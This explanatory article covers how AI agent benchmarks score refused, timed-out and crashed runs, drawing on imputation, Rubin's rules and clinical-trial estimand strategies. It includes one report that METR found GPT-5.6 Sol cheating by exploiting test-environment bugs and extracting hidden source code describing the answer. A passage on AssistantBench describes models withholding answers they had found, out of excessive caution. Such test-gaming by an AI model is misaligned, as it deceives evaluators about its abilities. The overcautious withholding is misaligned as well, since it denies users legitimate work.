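# Rubin's rules and failed agent runs: does imputing from a reference model give honest uncertainty?

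## What does a failed agent run do to a benchmark result?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and choosing each step based on the result of the last. Developers, companies and governments test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that each have a check for success. The main result is usually the share of tasks the agent solves. But some attempts end before there is anything to check, because the model refuses the task, the time limit passes, or the software around the model breaks. An evaluator then has to decide how to score those attempts and how much uncertainty they add to the main result.

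Statisticians have long faced the same problem in surveys and medical trials, where people skip questions or drop out. They often use imputation, which means replacing missing values with plausible ones. Some clinical trials fill in one group's missing outcomes using the outcomes of another group. An evaluator can likewise fill the gaps in one AI model's results using a second model's results. This easily produces a score, but it is harder to estimate how far off that score could be.

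### Wrong answers and failed runs

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. A run, or trial, is one attempt at a task. During the run, software called a harness or scaffold passes the task to the model, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results, repeating this until the model stops or is stopped. The run takes place in an environment, often an isolated computer with the necessary files on it. A grader then inspects what the agent has left behind. In Anthropic's example, an agent may finish by telling the user that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

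Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, is a typical case. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares each task to a timed exam. Each task has a written instruction, a computer image with software already installed, a known correct solution, tests that run after the agent stops, and limits on processors, memory and time. A run scores one if it passes the tests and zero otherwise, and the benchmark score is the average.

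A failed run is one that ends in a refusal, a timeout or a crash. A finished run with a wrong answer is not a failed run, because the grader has checked the work and the outcome is known. In a refusal, the model declines the task, so there is no work to check. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government-backed AI evaluators, ties the word "refusal" to safeguards, the measures that developers build in to stop a model from giving harmful help. In a timeout, the agent reaches the limit while it is still working. A crash is a technical failure, such as when the model's provider drops the connection, a login fails or the isolated computer stops working.

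Whether a failed run's outcome is missing depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it measures how often an agent delivers working code within an hour, a run that times out at one hour is an observed failure. The same timeout gives much less information about how often the agent would succeed with enough time. Similarly, a provider's outage may matter a great deal to a customer but reveal nothing about the model's skill.

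The categories are also hard to separate in practice. Buchanan and colleagues still grade timed-out runs in whatever state the agent left them, and 11.8% of the graded ones pass because the agent had done the task but not yet stopped. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe a case that resembles a refusal. The prompt for AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, tells agents not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld answers even after finding the right information. They did so out of excessive caution, not because of a safeguard, so this looks more like a finished run with a poor result.

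This matters because failed runs are common on some benchmarks. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests on the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, more than half of the unsuccessful runs were timeouts. The share ranged from 18% under Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% under Anthropic's Claude Code. These figures exclude about 27% of all runs, which the researchers had already set aside because of infrastructure errors. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, lists 215 runs lost to failed calls to a model's provider, compared with 768 runs in its main results.

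A benchmark can also score failed runs without anyone noticing. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models ran the companies in a simulated supply chain and decided what to order each period. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, as did 8 calls to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The software recorded each failed call as an order of zero and as a breach of the rules. This inflated both the count of violations and the measured swings in orders, which were a main subject of the study. Luna's failures came from a limit of 20 requests a minute, and they disappeared once the software stayed within the limit. Some of DeepSeek's failures continued. In a later round, seven calls each used up exactly 12,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) on hidden reasoning and returned no visible answer. The researchers now count cases where "the agent never decided" separately.

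### How sure is a success rate?

Suppose an evaluator wants the score of one model, the target model, and gives it 500 tasks with one run each. Of these runs, 400 finish, and 240 of the 400 succeed, a rate of 60%. The other 100 are failed runs. The evaluator also has results for a second model, the reference model, which finished 500 runs of its own and succeeded in half of them. The numbers are invented, though given Terminal-Bench's record, losing one run in five is hardly far-fetched. The two sets of runs are independent, as they would be if each model got its own random selection of tasks from the same large pool. (In real comparisons both models usually face the same tasks, and their results then tend to rise and fall together.)

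Leave the failed runs aside for a moment. The 60% rests on 400 runs, and another 400 from the same pool might have given 58% or 63%. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a success rate $\hat p$ from $n$ independent runs it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{400}} \approx 0.0245,$$

or about 2.4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 55.2% to 64.8%. There are refinements for small samples and extreme rates, such as the Wilson method that *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of logical reasoning, uses for its error bars. With 400 runs the Wilson interval goes from 55.1% to 64.7%, so the choice hardly matters here.

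If the evaluator repeated the whole study many times, with fresh tasks and fresh runs each time, about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals should contain the true success rate. The share that actually contain it is called the interval's coverage. An interval with a stated level of 95% and a coverage of 80% is overconfident. Some papers on agents use "coverage" differently. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, uses it to mean the share of planned runs that received a score.

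Intervals can also be too wide, covering the true value more often than their stated level. *Why and when multiple imputation works*, part of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, counts a procedure as valid if its intervals reach at least their stated level, so it accepts intervals that are too wide. Such intervals can still hide a real difference between two models. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, shows how intervals can be too wide even on ordinary benchmarks with no missing results. The formula above suits an evaluator who treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population of similar ones. If the only question is how the model does on exactly these tasks, the formula gives intervals that are too wide, because it includes variation from the choice of tasks. The formula is right for the 500 tasks in the example because they stand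 for a larger pool.

### Why the runs are missing

Dropping the 100 failed runs and reporting 60% is safe only if those runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the others. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by which data go missing.

Data are missing completely at random when the chance that a result is missing depends on neither the task nor how the run would have gone. Luna's rate limit nearly meets this condition, since arriving twenty-first in a minute doesn't make a request harder. The finished runs are then a fair sample, and losing the others only makes the estimate less precise.

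Data are missing at random when the chance of a gap does not depend on the outcome, once the evaluator accounts for what they can observe. The name is unfortunate, because the gaps may follow an obvious pattern. Suppose that 200 of the 500 tasks need a graphics processor, and that the machines that have one crash half the time, whatever the agent is doing. The 300 ordinary tasks all finish, with 210 successes (70%). Of the graphics tasks, 100 finish, with 30 successes (30%). The total is again 240 successes out of 400, or 60%. But the graphics tasks, which are harder, are now under-represented. An evaluator who applies each group's success rate to the whole group gets 210 + 60 = 270 successes out of 500, or 54%.

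Data are missing not at random when whether an outcome is missing is related to what it would have been, even after accounting for everything the evaluator can see. Timeouts are a natural example, since a run is often slow because the agent is stuck. If only 20 of the 100 failed runs would have succeeded with more time, the target model's true rate on the 500 tasks is 52%, but the evaluator could not tell this from the 400 finished runs. Assuming that none would have succeeded is just as risky. Buchanan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in one harness than in another under the standard time limits. Most of the difference disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long, so many of the runs that timed out in the slower harness would have succeeded with more time.

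The records seldom show which mechanism is at work, because the evidence needed to tell is missing. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), for example, treat safety refusals in two different ways in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, which tests a method of estimating models' abilities from incomplete tables of results. One simulation groups refusals with slow connections and rate limits, as outside disturbances that occur completely at random. Another, meant among other things to mimic tasks that trigger a model's safety mechanisms, deletes every wrong answer on the affected tasks, which makes the gaps far from random. The first treatment is hard to accept for refusals, because a model refuses in response to what a task contains, and there is no particular reason to expect the tasks it refuses to be of average difficulty.

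### Filling each gap once

If the evaluator assumes that the failed runs would have gone like the finished ones, the simplest approach is single imputation, which fills each gap with one value and then treats the dataset as complete. Entering 60 successes and 40 failures for the 100 failed runs gives 300 successes in 500 runs. The score is still 60%, but the standard error formula now uses 500 runs instead of 400, so the interval shrinks from 55.2–64.8% to 55.7–64.3%.

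The 100 extra results only repeat information from the first 400 runs, but the formula treats them as new evidence. The true standard error is still 2.4 points, so the narrower interval has about 92% coverage rather than 95%. If the evaluator instead fills each gap with a random draw that has a 60% chance of success, the draws add noise, which raises the true standard error to about 2.6 points. The formula still gives 2.2, and coverage falls to about 90%.

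These shortfalls are small because only a fifth of the runs are missing. If 100 runs had finished and 400 had failed, the evaluator could fill the table the same way and still report a margin of 4.3 points, when the correct margin would be 9.6.

Filling gaps with the average leaves an average success rate unchanged, but imputation can distort other quantities more. In *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation*, Näf (2026) removes about half the values of one variable from simulated data and replaces each with its best prediction. The filled-in points then lie exactly on a straight line, without the scatter of real data, and a slope whose true value is 1 is estimated at about 1.5. Using random draws around the prediction instead gives about 1.03. In a harder simulation, 95% intervals after a prediction-based method contained the truth only 35% of the time with 1,000 observations and 45.5% with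 2,000, mostly because the filled-in values were biased, not because the intervals were too narrow.

*SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data analysis, uses single imputation. The evaluators find missing results by comparing against a complete reference run, and they record each one as a failure. They call this "reference-based imputation", but the reference run supplies only the list of expected tasks, not their outcomes. The inserted zeros are correct if a crash should count as a failure, since this is then simply scoring. But if the score is meant to show what the agent would have done without the crash, each zero is a guess recorded as an observed result.

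The standard fix is multiple imputation. The evaluator fills in the missing results several times with random draws, then widens the interval to reflect how much the completed versions differ. The usual formulas for this are Rubin's rules, named after the statistician Donald Rubin.

In the 500-task example, the score could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the 100 failed runs would have succeeded, to 68%, if all of them would have. An evaluator who assumes that the target model would have matched the reference model's 50% success rate on those runs adds 50 successes to the 240 observed and reports 58%. The calculation for copied evidence no longer applies directly, because the imputed outcomes are based on 500 runs by another model and don't repeat the chance variation in the target model's own 400. But the 50% is still an assumption about 100 outcomes that nobody observed. What interval should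 accompany the target model's score?

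## How do evaluators handle refusals, timeouts and crashed runs?

Most evaluators handle a failed run in one of four ways, all simpler than imputing the missing outcome: they count the run as a failure, drop it from the calculation, run the task again, or let another model answer. The choice is often a default setting in the testing software, and readers cannot tell from the final score which one applied.

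### What each convention does to the score

In the 500-task example, 240 of the target model's 400 finished runs succeeded, and the other 100 runs failed. Counting the failed runs as unsuccessful gives a score of 48%, and dropping them gives 60%. The result of rerunning them depends on why they failed. If the cause was a rate limit, the reruns should succeed about as often as the other runs, which would bring the total to about 300 successes out of 500. The score would still be about 60%, but the evaluator would have 500 real results, which justify a narrower interval than 400 do. If the evaluator instead gives the 100 tasks to the reference model and it solves half of them, the total is 290 successes and the score is 58%.

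| Convention | Successes | Score | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count failed runs as failures | 240 of 500 | 48% | 43.6–52.4% |
| Drop failed runs | 240 of 400 | 60% | 55.2–64.8% |
| Run again (if all 100 finish and 60 succeed) | 300 of 500 | 60% | 55.7–64.3% |
| Let the reference model answer (if it solves 50) | 290 of 500 | 58% | 53.7–62.3% |

The first two intervals don't overlap, although both come from the same 500 runs. Each interval includes chance variation under its own convention, but not uncertainty about which convention is right.

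The effect is smaller in a real case with the same number of tasks. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) compares two agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent tries to fix by submitting a patch (a set of changes to the code). Both agents used the same version of GPT-4o, but SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the tasks and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads either way, by 15.6 percentage points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 points if tasks without a patch are excluded. But many agents on a leaderboard are only a point or two apart, and a shift of 2.3 points could reverse their order.

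Running a task again adds evidence instead of relying on an assumption, as the other conventions do. It also keeps the mix of tasks the same. In the earlier example of the crashing graphics machines, rerunning the lost tasks until they finished would give about 54% instead of 60%, with no statistical adjustment.

Retries can inflate an agent's score when the agent itself causes the failures. *Handling Errors*, part of the manual for the widely used testing framework Inspect, warns about agent bugs that only certain inputs trigger. If crashed runs are retried, those tasks get more attempts than the others, and so more chances to succeed. Suppose an agent solves a task in 30% of attempts, gets it wrong in 20% and crashes in the other 50%. Allowing one retry after a crash raises its success rate from 30% to 45%, and allowing unlimited retries raises it to 60%. The 60% figure describes the agent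 fairly if the provider's servers caused the crashes, but if the agent's own bug caused them, a user would see it succeed 30% of the time. The manual advises evaluators to check afterwards whether the retried tasks have significantly different results from the rest.

Retries also do little to fix refusals and timeouts. A model that refuses a task once will often refuse it again, and an agent that ran out of time because it was stuck will probably get stuck again.

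The fourth convention gives 58%, the same as imputation from the reference model in the previous section, but here the reference model has actually attempted the 100 tasks. If they are harder than average and it solves only 30, the score falls to 54%, while an evaluator who assumed a 50% success rate would still report 58%. But the score with a fallback measures the two models together, so it may be of little use to someone who wants to evaluate the target model alone.

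### Default settings in testing software

Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It offers all four conventions as settings, but by default it treats refusals and crashes in opposite ways.

By default, a refusal is treated like any other model output. The agent stops and the run is scored, typically as a zero, which Inspect's *Fallbacks* calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". How many refusals reach scoring depends partly on the type of agent. Inspect's basic agent retries a refused step only if the evaluator asks it to, while its more elaborate "deep agent" retries up to three times.

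A crash, by contrast, stops the whole evaluation by default. This is safe but wasteful when a provider's service is unreliable, so an evaluator can choose to tolerate errors in, for example, up to 10% of tasks. Inspect then leaves the crashed runs out of the score and displays a warning. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* works through a case with four runs: one right answer, one wrong answer, one error, and one unreadable verdict from the model acting as grader. The reported accuracy is one out of two. With another setting, Inspect grades whatever the agent had done before an error. If that partial work is wrong, the accuracy becomes one out of three.

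An evaluator can also set Inspect to treat refusals as errors. Suppose all 100 failed runs in the 500-task example are refusals. Under the default settings, the score is 48%. If the evaluator counts refusals as errors and also tolerates errors, Inspect drops the 100 runs and the score is 60%. The manual recommends counting refusals as errors to people who want to notice them, so an evaluator could easily raise a score by 12 percentage points without intending to.

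Inspect can preserve the reason for a zero, but the reason doesn't always reach the final metrics. Some scorers label a refusal or an empty reply "no answer" rather than "incorrect", though both count as zero. When Inspect averages several attempts at the same task, its default method converts "no answer" to zero before it calculates the metrics, so the label is lost. Scorers also differ in how well they detect refusals, which matters because a model can decline in ordinary words, without any signal from the provider that a safeguard stepped in.

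Retrying a crashed run is easier than getting it to finish. Inspect makes no retries by default, but an evaluator can request them for individual tasks or restart an interrupted evaluation. With agents, the restarts can go on forever, because a few runs hang, someone kills the program, and the restarted program hangs on the same tasks. Inspect therefore lets the evaluator mark the stuck runs as errors and close the evaluation. If nothing else is outstanding, Inspect gives the log the status "success", even though those runs never produced a result. To keep this from hiding a large outage, the evaluator can limit how many runs Inspect may close this way.

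The fallback setting works with Anthropic's Claude 5 models, which have safety classifiers that can block a request. When a classifier blocks one, Anthropic's servers can pass the same request to another Claude model, trying up to three fallbacks in order. For Claude Fable 5, whose published scores sometimes include help from a fallback, Inspect lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback. The switch applies to single requests, and an agent may make dozens in a run, so the fallback may answer just one of them or most of them. Inspect records which model answered each request, so an evaluator can find the affected runs. But when a fallback answers, the provider does not report which policy area triggered the block, which leaves the evaluator with less evidence about whether the blocked requests were mostly about, say, biology or hacking.

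MASEval, another software library for agent benchmarks, sorts failures by what caused them. According to MASEval's *Exception Handling*, an error counts against the agent if the agent supplied invalid input, such as text where a tool needs a number. If the input was valid but the tool broke, MASEval attributes the error to the environment. By default, it excludes environment errors, failures of the model that plays the user, and timeouts from the score. In its sample report, 60 of 100 tasks succeed and 92 are scored, so the success rate is 60/92, or 65.2%.

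Excluding a run makes sense when the database goes down, although the agent is sometimes responsible. If it sends a valid but very slow query that makes the database fail, the failure still counts as the environment's fault. Excluding timeouts is harder to defend. If the 100 failed runs in the 500-task example were timeouts, excluding them would give a score of 60%. If the evaluator graded the work as it stood at the time limit, and those runs passed at the rate Buchanan and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench, 12 of them would count as successes and the score would be about 50%. Excluding timeouts also favors agents that never give up. An agent that stops only when it has the right answer, and otherwise works until the time limit, would score 100% however few tasks it solved.

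MASEval's documentation includes code for rerunning tasks that failed because of environment errors, simulated-user failures or unexplained errors. The code doesn't rerun tasks that timed out, so they stay out of the score.

### Rules on public leaderboards

Leaderboard operators have more reason to settle these questions in advance, because each developer would prefer the convention that suits its own agent. Terminal-Bench runs on a framework called Harbor. According to Harbor's *Metrics*, the default is to average the results over all tasks and treat a missing result as zero. Benchmark publishers can replace this rule with their own.

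Terminal-Bench also fixes the time limits. Solving a task in time is part of the task, so a timeout on its leaderboard is an observed failure. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted results that would have put its agent, OB-1, in first place. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the company had given the agent 30 minutes for every task, while most tasks allowed only five. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks and shortened it for three. The organizers removed the score on the grounds that more time makes a task easier. OpenBlock Labs resubmitted with the correct limits and still took first place.

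For version 2.1, Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* requires at least five attempts at each task and forbids changes to time limits or computing resources. Developers may combine several batches of runs, including reruns of failed tasks, and a reviewer checks the whole submission before it appears on the leaderboard.

For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's organizers instead tried to make failed runs rare. They first ran the tasks with far more computing resources than necessary, a method from Anthropic's work on crashes in coding tests, and then chose limits that would not affect the scores. Every task now allows eight hours, and the most advanced models rarely or never run out of time. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and runs that exceed the model's output length limit. More time cannot fix a refusal, so the organizers removed two tasks. Removing a task for every model keeps the comparison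 fair, but the benchmark then doesn't measure performance on tasks of that kind, which may be the ones where safeguards matter most to a user.

SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* describes a summary file that counts empty patches separately from errors. Errors include patches that did not apply, containers (isolated environments for running code) that did not start, and timeouts. Two further counts show how many failures probably came from the infrastructure and how many could have come from either the infrastructure or the patch. These two counts are for information only and never reduce the total number of tasks.

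SWE-bench describes its main score in two ways. Its leaderboard reports "% Resolved" as a percentage of all the benchmark's tasks, but its FAQ defines the resolution rate as a percentage of submitted tasks. If an agent submits patches for 400 of 500 tasks and 240 of them work, the score is 48% under the first definition and 60% under the second. AISBench, a separate program that can run SWE-bench, reports both numbers. This takes no extra effort and shows readers how much the missing submissions affect the score.

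The Holistic Agent Leaderboard from Princeton University combines nine benchmarks and inherits their differing rules. Its software enforces a time limit where a benchmark has one. Kapoor and colleagues warn that if an agent hits a provider's rate limit and does not report the error, the software marks its answer as wrong instead of recording a crash. They also used a language model to search the logs of three benchmarks for technical obstacles, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, and found at least one in roughly 40% of unsuccessful runs. These obstacles did not necessarily cause the failures, since, as the researchers point out, an agent might have overcome the obstacle only to fail at the next step. Finding out would mean restoring the run to the moment of the error and continuing without the error, which they could not afford. Cost also limited them to a single run for most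 results, so there was seldom a second attempt to compare with the first. The team has since paused adding new models while it works on measuring agents' reliability.

### How often do evaluators report failed runs?

Masters and colleagues checked the code of 50 popular public repositories to see how it handled events such as crashes, timeouts and unreadable grades. They used a fixed version of each repository, saved in April 2026. Each repository had to be in active use and use its own code to calculate a number that a research paper might cite. The researchers chose the repositories by judgement rather than at random, to cover five categories, from coding benchmarks to general testing frameworks.

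None of the 50 repositories reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside its headline score. The researchers put 11 entries in the most serious group, where failures silently affect the score. Another 31 dropped failures with no visible count, and 9 recorded them somewhere other than next to the score. These numbers add up to 51 because OpenAI's simple-evals received two different grades. Its code for SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, handles failures differently from its code for other tests.

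Dropping runs can inflate a model's score. SimpleQA records a question as "not attempted" when its software cannot read the grader's verdict, and one of its reported scores excludes questions with that label. A model can therefore look very accurate on that score by avoiding every question it is unsure about. AgentBench divides the number of successes by the number of runs without errors. AgentBoard writes timeouts to an error file and leaves them out of its list of scores.

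The audit groups repositories by severity, however, so its three groups do not match the four conventions. VisualWebArena, a web-browsing benchmark in the most serious group, drops a task when it cannot read the grader's reply. The coding tool aider is in the group that supposedly drops failures, but it scores a run with an error as zero. The audit therefore does not establish how many repositories count failed runs as failures and how many leave them out. About 15 of the 50 repositories are tools for training models, where a mishandled crash distorts what the model learns more than any published score. Reading the code shows how a repository handles failed runs, but not how many there are.

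The finding that nobody reports the number beside the score is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the grades. SWE-bench is now a partial exception, since its summary file contains the counts, although the score does not. Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish the full record of every run and a list of what each score leaves out. Other people could then apply a different convention without paying for the runs again. They could also see which tasks are missing, the minimum they would need for any kind of imputation.

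### When the convention decides the result

METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the conventions can differ. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the task length, in hours of human expert work, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

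These runs ended with a result, and METR had to decide whether to count it, so they are only an analogy for failed runs, but the options are similar. METR's usual method is to mark cheating as failure, as Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* also does for single runs that exploit a loophole. That gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

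The interval after discarding is so wide because the cheating was not spread evenly over the tasks. Once METR removed the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR estimates the time horizon from how success declines as tasks get longer, so without the longest tasks the data barely limit how high the horizon could be. The interval around an ordinary success rate would not show that hard tasks were missing. In the 500-task example, dropping 100 runs widens the interval by only about one percentage point, even if those runs were on the 100 hardest tasks.

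METR's two intervals also don't account for the choice between them. Each estimate, 11.3 hours and 71 hours, lies outside the other's interval. METR published all three results and said it did not consider any of them a robust measurement of what the model can do.

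## What should the score mean when a run has no result of its own?

METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same runs, and none was miscalculated. They differ because the question "how good is the model?" doesn't specify how to count the runs where it cheated. Drug trials have the same problem. Patients stop taking the drug, add another one or die, and the estimated benefit depends on how the statisticians count them. The *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), which statisticians usually call E9(R1), sets out how to settle this before a trial begins. It is a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for testing medicines.

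### Settling the question before the analysis

An estimand is the exact quantity a trial is designed to estimate. To define one, researchers specify the treatment, the patients, the outcome recorded for each patient, and a summary of those outcomes, such as an average. They also decide how to handle intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. Suppose a painkiller trial records pain after 12 weeks. A patient who dies in week 8 has no pain score, while one who starts taking a second painkiller that week still has a score, but it no longer reflects the trial drug alone.

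Missing data are a separate problem from intercurrent events. In ICH's example from cancer research, a patient who switches to another treatment has had an intercurrent event, while a patient who is still well when the trial closes has missing data. The planners deal with the switch when they define the estimand, and with the missing data when they choose a statistical method. They have to define the estimand first, because they can't tell which measurements are missing until they know which ones it requires.

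For a benchmark, the "treatment" is a model with its agent software and safeguards, and the "patients" are the tasks. The outcome is whether a run passes, and the summary is the share of tasks passed. A refusal is an intercurrent event because the tested system does it during the run, but a result the evaluator loses because of a full disk is missing data.

Some cases are harder to classify. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the developer gets the original refusal back if a fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit. The log then records a refusal, even though the same request might have produced an answer an hour later.

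Applying the guideline to agent runs is an analogy, since ICH wrote it for medicines. A benchmark score describes one model, whereas trials usually compare two treatments, though the guideline also covers trials with a single group. Evaluators can do things that doctors can't, such as giving the same task to two models or to one model twice.

### Four ways to count a refusal

Under the treatment policy strategy, the outcome counts whether or not the intercurrent event happened. In the painkiller trial, the week-12 score counts even if the patient took a second painkiller, so the estimand is the effect of prescribing the drug, including whatever patients then do. The benchmark equivalent is the score of the system as deployed. If the product passes refused requests to a fallback model, the fallback's answers count. ICH notes that this strategy generally can't be used for death, because there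 is no later outcome. For the same reason, it can't be used for a refusal if no other model takes over.

The composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. A patient who stops because of side effects counts as a treatment failure, and a refused task counts as a zero. The resulting score measures how often the target model delivers a correct result on its own. It measures skill poorly, because a model that could easily have solved a refused task gets the same zero as one that could not.

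Under the hypothetical strategy, the outcome of interest is the one that would have occurred without the event. ICH wants the scenario spelled out. "If the patient had not taken extra medication" might mean that none was available or that the patient didn't need any, and the two could give different results. "If the model had not refused" is just as vague, since it might mean that the developer had switched off the safeguards or that someone had reworded the task so that it didn't trigger them.

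ICH is also sceptical of some hypotheticals. If a drug makes people too ill to continue, an estimate of how well it would have worked had they continued may be of little use to regulators. The case for using a hypothetical is stronger for AI, because a developer can switch safeguards off, and Anthropic offers a version of one model with fewer safeguards.

The principal stratum strategy changes the population. The estimand might be the drug's effect among patients who can tolerate it or, for a benchmark, the success rate on tasks the model would finish. ICH warns against confusing this with dropping the patients who stopped treatment, which is the equivalent of dropping failed runs. Patients who stop taking a new drug often differ from those who stop taking the old one, so comparing the patients left in each group mixes the effects of the drugs with differences between the patients. Comparing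 two models, each on the tasks it finished, likewise mixes differences between the models with differences between the tasks.

In most trials each patient gets only one of the treatments, so nobody can see who would have tolerated both. An evaluator can run both models on every task and keep the tasks that both finish. But a model may refuse a task on one attempt and accept it on the next, so a single run doesn't fully settle which tasks to keep.

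| Strategy | Nearest benchmark score | In the 500-task example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The system as deployed, with its fallback | 58%, if the fallback solves 50 of the 100 |
| Composite | A refusal counts as a failure | 48% |
| Hypothetical | The target model, had nothing interrupted it | Between 48% and 68% |
| Principal stratum | Only tasks the model would finish anyway | 60%, if it would always fail to finish the same 100 |

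ICH describes a fifth strategy, "while on treatment", which uses only what happened before the event. Terminal-Bench comes close to this when it grades a timed-out agent's unfinished work.

An evaluator can use different strategies for different events, such as counting refusals as failures, grading timeouts at the limit and rerunning crashes. This only works if the log records the true reason for each failed run. ICH gives the example of a patient recorded as "lost to follow-up" who in fact stopped because the drug wasn't working. The benchmark equivalent is a refusal that the software records as an empty answer.

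### The published scores of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. When these safeguards block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that independent testers using Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal unless they turned this fallback on. In Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 was automatic, and testers had to search a separate log to find it.

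Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, and ranked first. The fallback was used on about 8% of tasks. This is a treatment policy score, and publishing the 8% with it follows good clinical practice, since ICH suggests reporting how many patients took extra medication alongside the drug's effect.

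Readers can also use the share of diverted tasks to work out limits for the other estimands. If the blended success rate is $s$ and the fallback handled a share $f$ of the tasks, the fallback contributed between 0 and $f$ to that rate. Counting refusals as failures would give a score between $s-f$ and $s$. The target model's uninterrupted score could be anywhere from $s-f$ to $s+f$. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Artificial Analysis reports a score of 53% with 9% of questions diverted. Fable 5 would score between 44% and 53% with refusals counted as failures, and between 44% and 62% without interruptions. Opus 4.8 scored about 46% on the whole exam. If it did equally well on the diverted questions, it supplied about 4 of the 53 points, so Fable 5 would score about 49% with refusals counted as failures, still ahead of Opus 4.8.

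The choice matters far more on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the results page of another testing company, lists a score of 93.18% with the fallback on. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the company also published a version that counts each refusal as a failure, which lowers the score to 55.56% and moves Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The two scores differ by almost 38 points, while the margin of error printed beside the higher one is 1.94 points.

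If both scores come from the same set of answers, Opus 4.8 answered 37.6% of all the questions correctly, so the classifier blocked at least that many. It blocked at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 itself answered 55.6% correctly. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it was allowed to answer, and Opus 4.8 on at least 85% of the ones it took over. Fable 5's score of 55.56% is low almost entirely because of the safeguards, but a reader who saw only that score might conclude that the model is weak at science.

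Averages can hide the effect of refusals. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowers the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Someone choosing a model for general office work can ignore a difference that small, but refusals still matter to a chemist.

### Checking the figures for Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. Its benchmark turns long projects that experts had already completed at work into tasks with mostly automatic checks. Each run can last up to five hours, and only 3.8% of runs reach the limit. On the 152 public tasks, Claude Code with Fable 5 fully solves 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The main table lists the 22.0% result under Fable 5 alone, although Opus 4.8 did some of the work.

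*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 22.8% of "untouched" tasks, where it produced every response itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over at some point, and the combined rate was 22.0%. The article puts the share of refused tasks at about 35%.

These four numbers don't fit together. With 35% of tasks diverted, the combined rate should be

$$0.65 \times 22.8\% + 0.35 \times 17.6\% \approx 21.0\%.$$

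To get 22.0%, only about 15% of the tasks could have been diverted, and rounding can stretch that to 17% at most.

The discrepancy most likely comes from the combined rate. If each of the 152 tasks counts once, the only split that fits both separate rates is 23 passes on 101 untouched tasks and 9 passes on 51 diverted ones. That makes the diverted share 34%, close to the reported 35%. The 101 also fits the article's comparison on untouched tasks, where GPT-5.5's rate of 23.8% matches 24 passes. With this split, the combined rate would be 32 out of 152, or 21.1%. The published 22.0% can't come from one run per task, since 33 passes would give 21.7% and 34 would give 22.4%. But an average of 33.5 passes fits, and Sun and colleagues did run some systems several times on the same tasks. If this reconstruction is right, the discrepancy is 1.5 passes.

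The reconstructed counts give a score for each estimand:

| What the score measures | Passes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with its fallback | 32 of 152 | 21.1% |
| Fable 5, with diverted tasks as failures | 23 of 152 | 15.1% |
| Fable 5 on untouched tasks only | 23 of 101 | 22.8% |
| Fable 5, had nothing interrupted it | 23 to 74 of 152 | 15.1–48.7% |

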